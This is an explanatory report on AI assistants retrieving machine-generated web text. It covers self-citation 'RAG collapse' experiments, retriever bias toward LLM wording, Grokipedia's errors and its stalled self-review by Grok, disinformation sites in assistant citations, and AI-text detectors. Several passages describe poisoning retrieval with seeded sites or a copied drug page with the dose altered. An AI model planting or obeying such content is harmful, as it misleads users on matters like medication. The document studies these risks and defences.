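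Machine-generated text also lacks many of the clues that reveal copying. Editors can spot agency copy because whole paragraphs match, and the inspectors spotted the Niger forgeries partly by their misspellings and wrong titles. A model spells correctly and paraphrases well enough to get past ordinary duplicate detection, as Metales and colleagues found.

The volume of machine-generated text is also much larger. Curveball's hundred reports over 21 months misled several agencies, and the egg site and its sister sites held thousands of times as many posts. The Commission's staff, who had access to everything the agencies had used, read thousands of pages and interviewed hundreds of officials to trace a handful of claims. An assistant has a few seconds per question. It could trace the one or two claims on which a medical answer depends, but the search company would have to trace most others in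 advance, when it builds its index.

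## What happens when assistants retrieve text written by models

Researchers have simulated a model retrieving web pages made from its own answers, and a search engine's results filling with machine-written pages. In these experiments, the answers grew more alike or relied on fewer original sources, but accuracy hardly changed in those that measured it.

### A model that reads its own answers

Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, giving it the same web pages each time. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the web pages with it, and asked again. By the fifth round, all ten answers listed exactly the same streamers. xQc was in every answer, and Ninja, who had often appeared in the first answers, was in none.

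They call this RAG collapse, after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for that question. In every round, the model answered ten times and then turned one or more of the answers into articles, with instructions not to change the answer. The three designs differed in how the articles got back to the model. The table gives the share of questions that ended in collapse with GPT-5.2 Chat, which ChatGPT used at the time.

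| Design | What happens after each round | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every page | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original page | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | One new article joins the original pages in a pool, and a search tool picks the ten most relevant passages | 77.2% | 75.4% |

Collapse means that all ten answers to a comparison question, such as one about the best restaurants in San Francisco, name the same things. For advice questions, it means that GPT-5.2 judged all ten pairs of answers it compared from a round to be paraphrases of each other.

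Across all models and designs, 79.6% of simulations ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition in the first round, before the model had seen its own articles. For the advice questions in the table, the first-round figure was between 21% and 32%, so the loop explains less of their collapse than the final percentages suggest. When Druck and Smith ran the rounds without adding self-authored articles, as a control, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling and did not collapse.

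A single self-authored article was sometimes enough to cause collapse. In the second round of Replace One, one of the model's five to ten references was an article it had written, and 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed, up from 3%. Replacing every page at once brought the figure to only 28.7%.

Chance partly determines which answers survive. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different lists. Names that appeared in only a few of the first ten answers usually vanished, but even names that appeared in all ten vanished 7 to 10% of the time. When the question was about the best video games ever made, Half-Life was in every answer at first but in none by the end.

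The simulated web is much more closed than the real one. In Replace One, no original page is left by the tenth round. The Search design keeps the originals but adds a new self-authored article every round for up to 30 rounds, and nobody else publishes anything. Druck and Smith left out other new pages because they would have had to guess their number and content.

### Why self-authored pages attract citations

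The articles might have had this effect because a model wrote them, or because the same model wrote them. To find out, Druck and Smith looked at the second round of Replace One, where one self-authored article competes with the remaining original pages. The citation rate was 38.9% for self-authored articles, 9.4% for original pages that the detector GPTZero classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% for pages it classed as human-written. (The first figure matches the AI-generated share of ChatGPT's January references only by coincidence.)

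Higher quality does not seem to fully explain why self-authored articles were cited more often. GPT-5.2 scored every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles scored much higher for answering the question directly but about the same for accuracy. Among references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship accounted for 26 percentage points of the citation rate and AI origin for none.

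This counts against discounting every machine-generated page. About 40% of the original pages for these comparison questions were already AI-generated, yet only 3% of the questions started out collapsed. An assistant that discounted all those pages would lose some of their information to prevent an effect that the experiment found only in pages made from the model's own answers. Discounting might also fail to prevent the effect, because a single self-authored article that a detector missed could start a collapse, and no detector would catch an article that a person wrote by hand from the model's list.

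A narrower remedy is to discount pages that repeat the assistant's earlier answers, since their agreement with the model is almost no evidence that the answers are correct. Druck and Smith expect these pages to be harder to identify than AI text in general. But the company that runs an assistant has an advantage over outsiders because it could compare a page with the answers its model has given to the same question.

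The finding that AI origin adds nothing has limits. ChatGPT had already cited every original page in this comparison, so the experiment could not show whether ChatGPT favours AI text when choosing what to cite. ChatGPT may also have written some of those pages. Druck and Smith fed only self-authored articles back into the loop, and they acknowledge that adding other AI text round after round might cause collapse too.

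It is also uncertain that self-authorship is the cause. The first article comes from an answer based on all the original pages, so it combines information that is spread across them. A model told to cite everything that informed its answer will find most of its points there. An article compiled from the same pages by a person or a different model might be cited just as often. Druck and Smith did not test such an article, though they suggest testing whether one model over-cites another's articles.

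### Do models prefer their own writing?

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for such a preference in data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's. All five preferred model-written text. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

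But the models had no clear preference for their own descriptions. Every model tended to choose certain models' texts, and some models chose AI text more often than others did. After allowing for both, Żatuchin found that a model picked its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. A difference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

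In that experiment the two descriptions drew on the same facts, so the choice depended on wording. A page made from a model's own answer also has the advantage of agreeing with what the model would have said anyway. Żatuchin found a much larger own-model effect in an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which each model's own passage restated what the model would already have answered. The effect was nearly as large between models of the same family. These results suggest that models cite self-authored pages more for their content than for their style, but nobody has separated the two effects in current models.

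In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) also found that wording made little difference when models answered factual questions. They gave four models 2,391 questions, each with five Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer. The models saw the pages as originals, as extracts, or as summaries, paraphrases and lists of facts written by another model. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the text still contained the answer. When it did, the models did about as well with the AI-written versions as with the originals or extracts.

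Telling a model who wrote each source, which Druck and Smith did not do, can also change what it cites. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that adding authorship information changed the quality of three models' attributions by 3 to 18%, and that models can favor sources with an explicit human author. If a company tells its model which sources a detector flagged as machine-written, the model might therefore discount those sources by an amount the company did not choose.

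### Synthetic pages in the search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, studied an earlier step, in which a search system selects the pages the model will see. The three, who work at the South Korean search company Naver, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. Then GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, wrote 20 more pages per question, imitating a content farm, a business that mass-produces pages to attract search traffic. For each page, it merged a random selection of the Google results into one article and added keywords to help it rank.

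Yu and colleagues added these pages one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages for each question were synthetic. They ranked the pages with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and separately with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also wrote the answers, and GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, checked them.

They repeated the experiment with a second set of synthetic pages, which they designed to mislead. A model wrote clickbait drafts without the Google results and then replaced facts in them with plausible false ones. The table shows what happened with each set once two-thirds of the pages were synthetic.

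| Synthetic pages | Ranking | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged from Google results | BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
| Merged from Google results | GPT-5-nano | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Misleading | GPT-5-nano | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

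The merged pages were overrepresented among the top results. When they made up half of the pool, they already filled 68% of the top ten under BM25 and 76% under GPT-5-nano's ranking. Accuracy stayed at around 68 to 70%.

Part of the reason is probably that the merged pages were better. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the Google results. A page could presumably fail this test by not answering the question, so the remaining Google results weren't necessarily false. An article that merges several pages has more chances to include the right answer than any one of them.

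However, the merged pages added no new research, because all 20 came from the same ten Google results, apart from anything GPT-5-nano added from its training data. By the end, a typical top ten held eight merged pages and two originals. A merged page was more likely to be right than an original, but its agreement with the other pages was weaker evidence of accuracy.

The misleading pages did little damage. GPT-5-nano's ranking kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. Under BM25 they made up as much as 24% of the top ten when half the pool was synthetic, but the answering model almost never cited them. Yu and colleagues conclude that such pages still lower accuracy, because it fell from 68.2% to 65.6% under BM25. That drop is weak evidence, since changes of this size can happen by chance. Accuracy also moved between 66.6% and 69.0% under GPT-5-nano's ranking, when almost no misleading pages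 reached the top ten.

The merged pages, unlike the misleading ones, reused the content and keywords of pages that Google already ranked highly. That overlap, rather than the falsehood of the misleading pages, may explain the rankings. Someone who wanted to deceive an assistant could copy a good page about a drug and change only the dose. Yu and colleagues didn't test that, and they note that a real attacker might be much more skilled than their simulated one.

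Their experiment also covers only one generation of copying. Every merged page came directly from the Google results, and no model wrote a page from another synthetic page. If each generation introduced a few errors, accuracy could hold up in the first generation and decline in later ones.

### Why search tools can favour AI wording

The merged pages may have ranked well because of what they said. To test whether wording alone affects rank, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 reword about 5,000 research abstracts and 110,000 Wikipedia passages while keeping the content the same. They then searched the rewrites and originals together. In a sample of pairs, human raters almost always found the two versions equally relevant.

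BM25 put a relevant human abstract first for 26.7% of queries and a relevant rewrite first for 21.0%. Neural retrievers, which turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and compare those, put rewrites first more often. ANCE, for example, put a human abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a rewrite first for 24.7%. The gap was wider for re-rankers, which reorder a first list of results. MonoT5 put a human abstract first for 19.7% of queries and a rewrite first for 39.7%. Dai and colleagues named this tendency to favor rewrites source bias.

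Researchers suspected that retrievers favor AI text because of its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. AI text has lower perplexity than human text, and neural retrievers are built on language models, so they might match AI text more easily. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation. Two papers from 2026 point instead to the examples that developers use to train retrievers.

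*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared four retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. Before training, the retrievers had no common preference. One of them, Contriever, ranked a human abstract first for 27.7% of queries and an AI rewrite first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

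Contriever could come to prefer either human or AI text, depending on its training data. When Xion and Nejdl trained it on the human-written Wikipedia passages, it ranked a human passage first for 41.7% of queries and an AI rewrite first for 14.6%. When they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, it ranked a human passage first for 22.1% and a rewrite first for 36.7%. Most of the other retrievers also came to favour AI text after training on it, though one still preferred human text on the Wikipedia questions.

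MS MARCO has this effect even though it dates from 2016, long before ChatGPT. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to associate these features with relevance will also score AI wording higher.

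Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favored AI-written text on every dataset, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight had no consistent preference.

The researchers also trained new retrievers with different examples of irrelevant passages. When the examples were passages marked as relevant to other queries, and so about as polished as the relevant ones, AI rewrites got about 51% of the top five places, with higher places counting more. They got about 55% when the examples came from the whole collection. The more balanced training reduced the bias but also made the retriever less effective.

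Another remedy works on a retriever that is already trained. Let v be the list of numbers for a passage, treated as a vector, and let n be the average direction from human originals to their AI rewrites, scaled to length one. Replacing v with

v − (v · n)n

removes the part of the vector that points toward AI wording. Across five retrievers, this left between 10% and 67% of the original bias.

The 2026 papers largely contradict the perplexity explanation. In Xion and Nejdl's tests, the version that was more predictable to the retriever got the higher score only about half the time. Huang and colleagues found a link between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, but it accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. They think training on relevance labels plausibly contributes to source bias, but they don't claim it is the only cause.

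A search company that ignores a page's origin may still treat human and AI text unequally, because its retriever may favour AI wording. It can reduce this bias without an accurate detector, since it doesn't have to decide whether any particular page is AI-generated. The case for doing so is strongest for AI-assisted text, because all the rewrites in these experiments were of human-written content. The experiments don't show how the same retrievers would rank pages whose ideas also came from a model.

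### Less variety, similar accuracy

Druck and Smith measured how varied the answers were, but did not check whether they got worse. They deliberately left out factual questions, which should get the same answer every time. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) gives the example of who won the 2024 Super Bowl.

For restaurants, less variety means that a place two users in ten would have heard about may disappear from the answers, possibly for reasons unrelated to its food. For the question about Zofran and bisacodyl, users need the right answer, and variety is useful mainly because it can expose a wrong one. Suppose that most pages call the combination safe and one pharmacist's page warns against it. If eight of the top ten results are pages merged from the same few sources, the warning is less likely to reach the model. Average accuracy could stay the same, as it did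 in Yu and colleagues' experiment, while the assistant became worse at detecting its own mistakes.

Yu and colleagues make a similar point when they call such a system brittle, but they did not test that claim. A test could change a fact in the original pages, as when a regulator revises a drug label, and measure how long the synthetic pages cause the system to keep giving the old version.

Some evidence suggests that retrieval has so far made answers more varied. In October 2025, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reported that models made a wider range of claims when they could retrieve documents, though still a narrower range than a web search turned up. This is compatible with the simulations, because retrieval adds variety as long as the documents contain claims the model would not make without them, and pages made from the model's own answers contain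 no such claims.

None of these experiments shows collapse in a live assistant. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they already filter out near-duplicates. OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour, and Anthropic gave a similarly general reply. The retrievers in the source bias experiments are research models, and commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links. Bing did not favour machine-written sites in He and Govindan's test.

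A more direct test would be to ask live assistants the same questions every few months and measure whether their answers become more alike. Researchers would also need to know which pages each assistant had read, because answers can also converge when a new model replaces an old one or when people come to agree.

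## Whether machine-generated sources are less accurate

A page can repeat other pages word for word and still be right, so an assistant must consider accuracy separately from independence. If models make more mistakes than people, their pages may deserve less weight for that reason alone. But the assistant should compare machine-generated pages with human-written ones that are alike in everything else it can observe, mainly their publisher, topic and cited sources.

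Suppose that careful websites get 2% of their claims wrong and careless ones 10%, whether people or machines write them. If 80% of machine-generated claims and 20% of human ones are on careless sites, then 8.4% of machine-generated claims are wrong, compared with 3.6% of human ones. In this case, a label marking a claim as machine-generated would be useful only as a sign of a careless site, so it wouldn't help an assistant that could already identify those sites. Assistants often won't be able to, since they cite so many obscure sites.

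If a model's pages are worse because the model cites poor sources, an assistant that checks those sources has already allowed for the problem. Discounting the pages further because AI wrote them would count the problem twice.

People have been wrong before about who writes accurately. In 2005, experts checked a set of articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica and found about as many errors in each. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) describes this result as surprising at the time.

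### Grokipedia's mistakes

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok, launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. A March 2026 estimate put the number of times AI systems cited Grokipedia at 356,000, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited Grokipedia most often (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

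In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism, checked Grokipedia's two articles about himself in November 2026. One article adds 19 years in minor league baseball to his career, because Grok confused him with a player of the same name who died in 2002. He found 32 errors in the other, a 5,600-word article about the right man. Only seven were inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won.

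Wikipedia's article on Adair has 700 words and no errors. Grokipedia's is longer, but length alone is unlikely to explain its errors. At Grokipedia's rate of one error every 175 words, a 700-word article would have four on average, and if errors occurred at random, it would have none only about 2% of the time. They probably don't occur at random, because Grok borrowed from Wikipedia's article and added details from assorted websites, and obscure details are harder to get right.

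Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from those additions. He found that AI is good at finding facts on obscure websites, and that Grokipedia often has context Wikipedia lacks. Wikipedia's article about him focuses on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. An assistant that excluded Grokipedia would avoid the 32 errors but might also miss facts it could have confirmed elsewhere.

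Two people who checked the first version of Grokipedia in October 2025 also found that fabrication was not the main problem. In *Grokipedia* (2025), Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger traced several inaccuracies to bad sources and judged most errors minor, such as a plausible but mistaken inference. In *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), a specialist confirmed all the entry's quotations from Tolkien, Lewis and Auden, but called the entry "dangerously almost accurate".

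*Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026) describes a worse case. Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, found that his Grokipedia entry got the basic facts of his life right but described reporting by him, criticism of that reporting and his response to the criticism, none of which had happened.

Studies of Grokipedia's sources cover many more articles, though they don't count errors. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 articles from Grokipedia's launch with Wikipedia. Sites that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable received 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. More than half of the Grokipedia articles were openly adapted from Wikipedia. Among the rest, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Triedman works part-time for an arm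 of the Wikimedia Foundation, and Wikipedia's editors can be expected to follow their own ratings, but ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, collected that September. Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia had 21.8. The share of academic sources was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated content, such as tweets and forum comments, was nearly five times as high on Grokipedia. A page with fewer and weaker sources may still be accurate, but an assistant has less to check it against.

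None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI authorship. Grokipedia and Wikipedia have different writers, but also different owners, sourcing rules and ways of fixing mistakes. The evidence is enough to justify trusting Grokipedia less than Wikipedia, but not to determine how an assistant should treat a page that a model wrote for a hospital.

### Two encyclopedias that models wrote

A comparison of two AI-written encyclopedias shows how much accuracy can vary among machine-generated sources. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, write encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. They then compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited topics. Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against Wikipedia, and separately against a list of other vetted sites.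 They did this work between January and March 2026.

| Verdict on the claims | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia supports them | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Wikipedia contradicts them | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Wikipedia doesn't settle them | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Other sites support them | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Other sites contradict them | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Other sites don't settle them | 23.0% | 24.9% |

Sources contradicted Grokipedia's claims more than twice as often as the other encyclopedia's, but both would get the same AI flag. An assistant would therefore learn more about accuracy from the site's name than from the flag.

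The rates are less certain than their decimals suggest. Saeed and Razniewski built one of the two encyclopedias they compared. A person who rechecked 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts counted 24 contradicted claims, down from 33 originally. The comparison also can't show how accurate either encyclopedia is relative to human writing, because it used Wikipedia as the answer key.

A source can also contain many invented claims even if few are contradicted. In a random sample of LLMpedia articles, Wikipedia had an entry on only 57% of the subjects. On those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the gap to Wikipedia's limited coverage rather than to falsehoods. That may be right for many claims, but reference works rarely contradict a detail that a model has made up. Wikipedia's article on Adair presumably doesn't mention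 an award from Manhattan College, so this method would have classed the invented award as unsettled. The unsettled share also rose for more obscure subjects, where an assistant most needs to know whether a page is reliable.

Accuracy varied between models and between ways of using the same model, and a reader of the finished page can't see which model was used or how. On articles about the US civil rights movement, ancient Babylon and Dutch colonisation, 98.3% to 99.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims that the checker could settle were correct, compared with 93.7% to 96.5% for Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta. In another test, GPT-5-mini's figure was 96.3% when it first drafted a fact sheet and rated its own confidence. Without those steps and with more time to reason, the figure fell to 90.7% because the model added speculative detail.

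The figures describe models in use in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But pages stay online long after companies have replaced the models that wrote them, so assistants still cite text by models from 2023. A page's date, if it has one, may be a better guide to its error rate than a flag that covers every model since ChatGPT.

An accurate source can also be slanted. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier to compare biographies of 1,614 American politicians on the two encyclopedias in November 2026. Grokipedia's biographies of about nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats read as if a more conservative author had written them. One Grokipedia sentence introduces Mike DeWine, who signed an abortion ban as governor of Ohio, as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". That description may well be true, and it would pass a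 fact-check. Similarly, when Saeed and Razniewski told models to write from a left-leaning or a conservative viewpoint, the vocabulary shifted on contested topics but the share of correct claims hardly changed.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, warns against assuming that every AI error is a hallucination, meaning something the model invented. A page can also be wrong because the facts have changed since a model wrote it, or because its publisher wanted to deceive people. An assistant needs different checks for each kind of error.

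The assistant can catch an invented claim by checking whether the page's cited source supports it. It also has to confirm that the source is about the same person or thing. Without that second check, it would accept the claim about Adair's baseball career, because the seasons and home runs presumably come from real records of the other Bill Adair.

Grokipedia became neglected in 2026. Readers can't edit its articles, but they can suggest changes for Grok to review. In the first few months, Grok typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes. It removed the false passage about Savage early in the year. Savage's follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026), quotes Grok's reasoning, which relied on Savage's own blog post and on a timeline that didn't fit.

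Then, on April 24, the reviews stopped. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggestion in the following three months, with 13,002 suggestions waiting in the queue. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. SpaceX sold shares to the public on June 12, but its article still didn't mention this when they wrote in August. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September.

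If Savage had complained in May, the false passage would have stayed up all summer, and any assistant that retrieved it would have had no sign that the site had stopped making corrections. AI authorship doesn't cause this problem, since people abandon websites too. A search company could detect it by comparing successive copies of a site, as DiResta and Robertson did. It could then give less weight to the site's claims about anything that might have changed, while trusting its article on the Battle of Hastings as much as before.

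By February 2026, while Grokipedia's review process was still working, Grok was both suggesting and approving most of the changes, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). A model that reviews its own suggestions is likely to miss the errors it tends to make, so Grokipedia's "fact-checked by Grok" label is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Content farms and planted claims

A content farm such as the egg site earns money from visitors whether or not its articles are accurate, so its errors are likely to come more from neglect than from a wish to deceive. Seeded networks, by contrast, are groups of sites that publish false claims so that search engines and assistants will pick them up.

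*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) audited how often assistants cite unreliable sites. It used 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Some prompts asked the assistant to check a claim, and others came from a user who already believed it.

| Assistant, 2025 | Citations per chat | Citations to low-credibility sites | Chats citing a disinformation site |
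|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 1.1% | 4% |

Only a small share of the citations were bad, but they still reached many users because each chat contained so many links. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as *News Pravda*.

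Vykopal and colleagues found these sites by looking up each domain in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 outlets, and in lists of fact-checkers and known disinformation sites. They didn't use an AI detector. An assistant can avoid *News Pravda* without checking whether a person or a model wrote the article. An AI flag might even do harm, since it would miss propaganda written by people and catch honest pages written by models.

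Some domains have no rating, and Vykopal and colleagues had to leave them out. Someone who wants to plant a claim can register a new site in an afternoon, or use one with no record of deception, as in the tests with the invented Google update and the BBC journalist's blog post. In those tests, the useful warning was that no other site had reported the story.

An assistant may also cite a propaganda article in order to rebut it. The audit's figures therefore measure exposure, and assistants probably repeated the false claims less often than they cited the sites. The rates may also be out of date. Even in 2025, low-credibility sites made up 0.4% of GPT-5's citations with its thinking mode on, compared with 2.2% with it off.

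### Where AI text does as well or better

In some comparisons, machine-generated text has matched or beaten human text. The merged pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment did better than the Google results they were made from, and the AI-written summaries that Ross and colleagues tested worked about as well as the original Wikipedia pages when they kept the answer. In both cases the model was rewriting text it had been given rather than writing from memory, so it had less to invent, though it could still leave something out.

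Models can also be better than volunteers at finding sources. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) describes SIDE, a system that looked for Wikipedia citations that didn't support their claims and suggested replacements. For the tenth of claims that looked least verifiable, SIDE's first suggestion got over 60% more votes from Wikipedia users than the existing citation. The comparison was with some of Wikipedia's worst citations, and it predates ChatGPT.

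Some human-written medical sources are very accurate. In 2014, *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* compared German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. The articles were 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete, and completeness fell to 68% on how the body absorbs and removes a drug. A machine-generated page is unlikely to be more accurate, but it could still help someone asking about Zofran and bisacodyl if it covered something Wikipedia left out and the assistant could confirm that information from the drugs' labels.

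### When a publisher rating is enough

If one model writes everything on a site, labeling its pages as AI-generated adds nothing to a rating of the site's accuracy. Grok writes all of Grokipedia, for example, so an assistant that has measured Grokipedia's error rate has already accounted for Grok's mistakes. The same is true of a propaganda network or content farm that someone has rated.

A rating is less useful for publishers that mix human and AI text. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists AI mistakes at news organisations, including the *New York Times*. An assistant that trusted everything from a highly rated newspaper would accept those mistakes. The list can't show whether AI-assisted articles are less accurate on average, because it leaves out AI-assisted articles without mistakes and errors that reporters made unaided.

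Researchers could properly test an AI flag on sites that have both flagged and unflagged pages. They could start with the 105 pages from Reddit and PubMed Central that Pangram flagged in the Northwestern audit, match each with an unflagged page on the same topic from the same site, and have experts check both without knowing which was flagged. If people got 2% of claims wrong and models got 4% wrong, about 1,100 claims from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would require roughly ten claims per page, or somewhat more if errors cluster on certain pages.

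An AI flag may be a reasonable stopgap for sites without a rating, but if the site is large, a search company can do better by checking a random sample of its claims. A sample of thirty claims would contain three errors on average if the site gets 10% of its claims wrong, and 0.6 if it gets 2% wrong. A site with only one or two pages can't be sampled this way, so the assistant would have to check the particular claim it wants to use.

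## How well machine-generated text can be recognised

An assistant can't label or discount a page as machine-generated unless it can recognise machine-generated text, though it can rate a website's accuracy without knowing who writes it. It could look for traces of AI in the wording, either with a trained detector or by prompting a general model. It could also look for a mark that someone added on purpose, such as a statistical pattern in the choice of words or a signed record of the text's history.

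Text that a model wrote from start to finish can now be recognised reliably if nobody tried to disguise it. Tewari (2025) observed in *Fortune* that rules about AI text are relatively easy to write, but the article's headline doubted that anyone would ever find a reliable way to recognise such text. That doubt is common, and it is still fairly justified for edited and disguised text.

### Trained detectors

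Developers build a detector by collecting human texts, having models write on similar subjects, and training a network to tell the two apart. The detector gives each text a score and classifies it as AI-written if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text by mistake. Catching 97% of AI text is therefore impressive only if the false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, is low.

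*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li) tested seven older research detectors on subjects and models that were new to them. The detectors caught little machine-generated text at a fixed false positive rate, and moderate effort was enough to evade them.

Commercial detectors now do much better. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages by 99 established writers, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-generated. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. Of 297 passages that current models wrote from a plain prompt, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

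Originality.ai's false alarms affect its estimate that 10.4% of the pages cited in AI Overviews are AI-generated. A false-alarm rate of 4% would account for about a third of that figure. The effect is probably smaller, because the detector wrongly flagged only about 1% of the blog posts and scientific passages, which resemble cited web pages more than fiction does.

In tests like this one, the researchers know who wrote each text, but they usually can't know this for text on the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos took 15 recent articles from each of seven sites that journalists had reported as AI-written. Pangram classified 30 of the 105 articles as human and 17 as mixed. The researchers counted three of the mixed articles as human too, which gives a miss rate of 31%. Pangram's average confidence in the 30 human verdicts was 1, the maximum, so an assistant could not have used low confidence to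 identify the doubtful cases.

The 31% figure is right only if a model wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't confirm. Such sites may also reprint agency copy or pay an occasional writer, in which case the detector was right not to flag some of the articles counted as misses. GPTZero missed about as many articles, but not all the same ones. An assistant that flagged a page whenever either detector did would have missed 23 articles, or 22%, but would also have had both detectors' false alarms.

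### General models with a prompt

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, and people mocked the magazine for thinking a chatbot could tell. The accusation against the story's author was not upheld, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models can now tell whether AI wrote a text about as well as specialised detectors can.

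Each model read one document at a time, without web access or examples. It was prompted to estimate the AI's share of the prose and, separately, of the ideas, each from 0 to 1, and to support both estimates with quotations and reasons. A share of at least 0.5 counted as AI. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public datasets of news, fiction, student essays, peer reviews and web text.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none. That difference is too small to show which detector is better, and even a detector that flagged none of the 9,687 texts could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.03%.

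One of the authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram, and another works at Google DeepMind. Both companies also supported the research with awards, so both have a stake in the main result. But in Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged human text at a similarly low rate.

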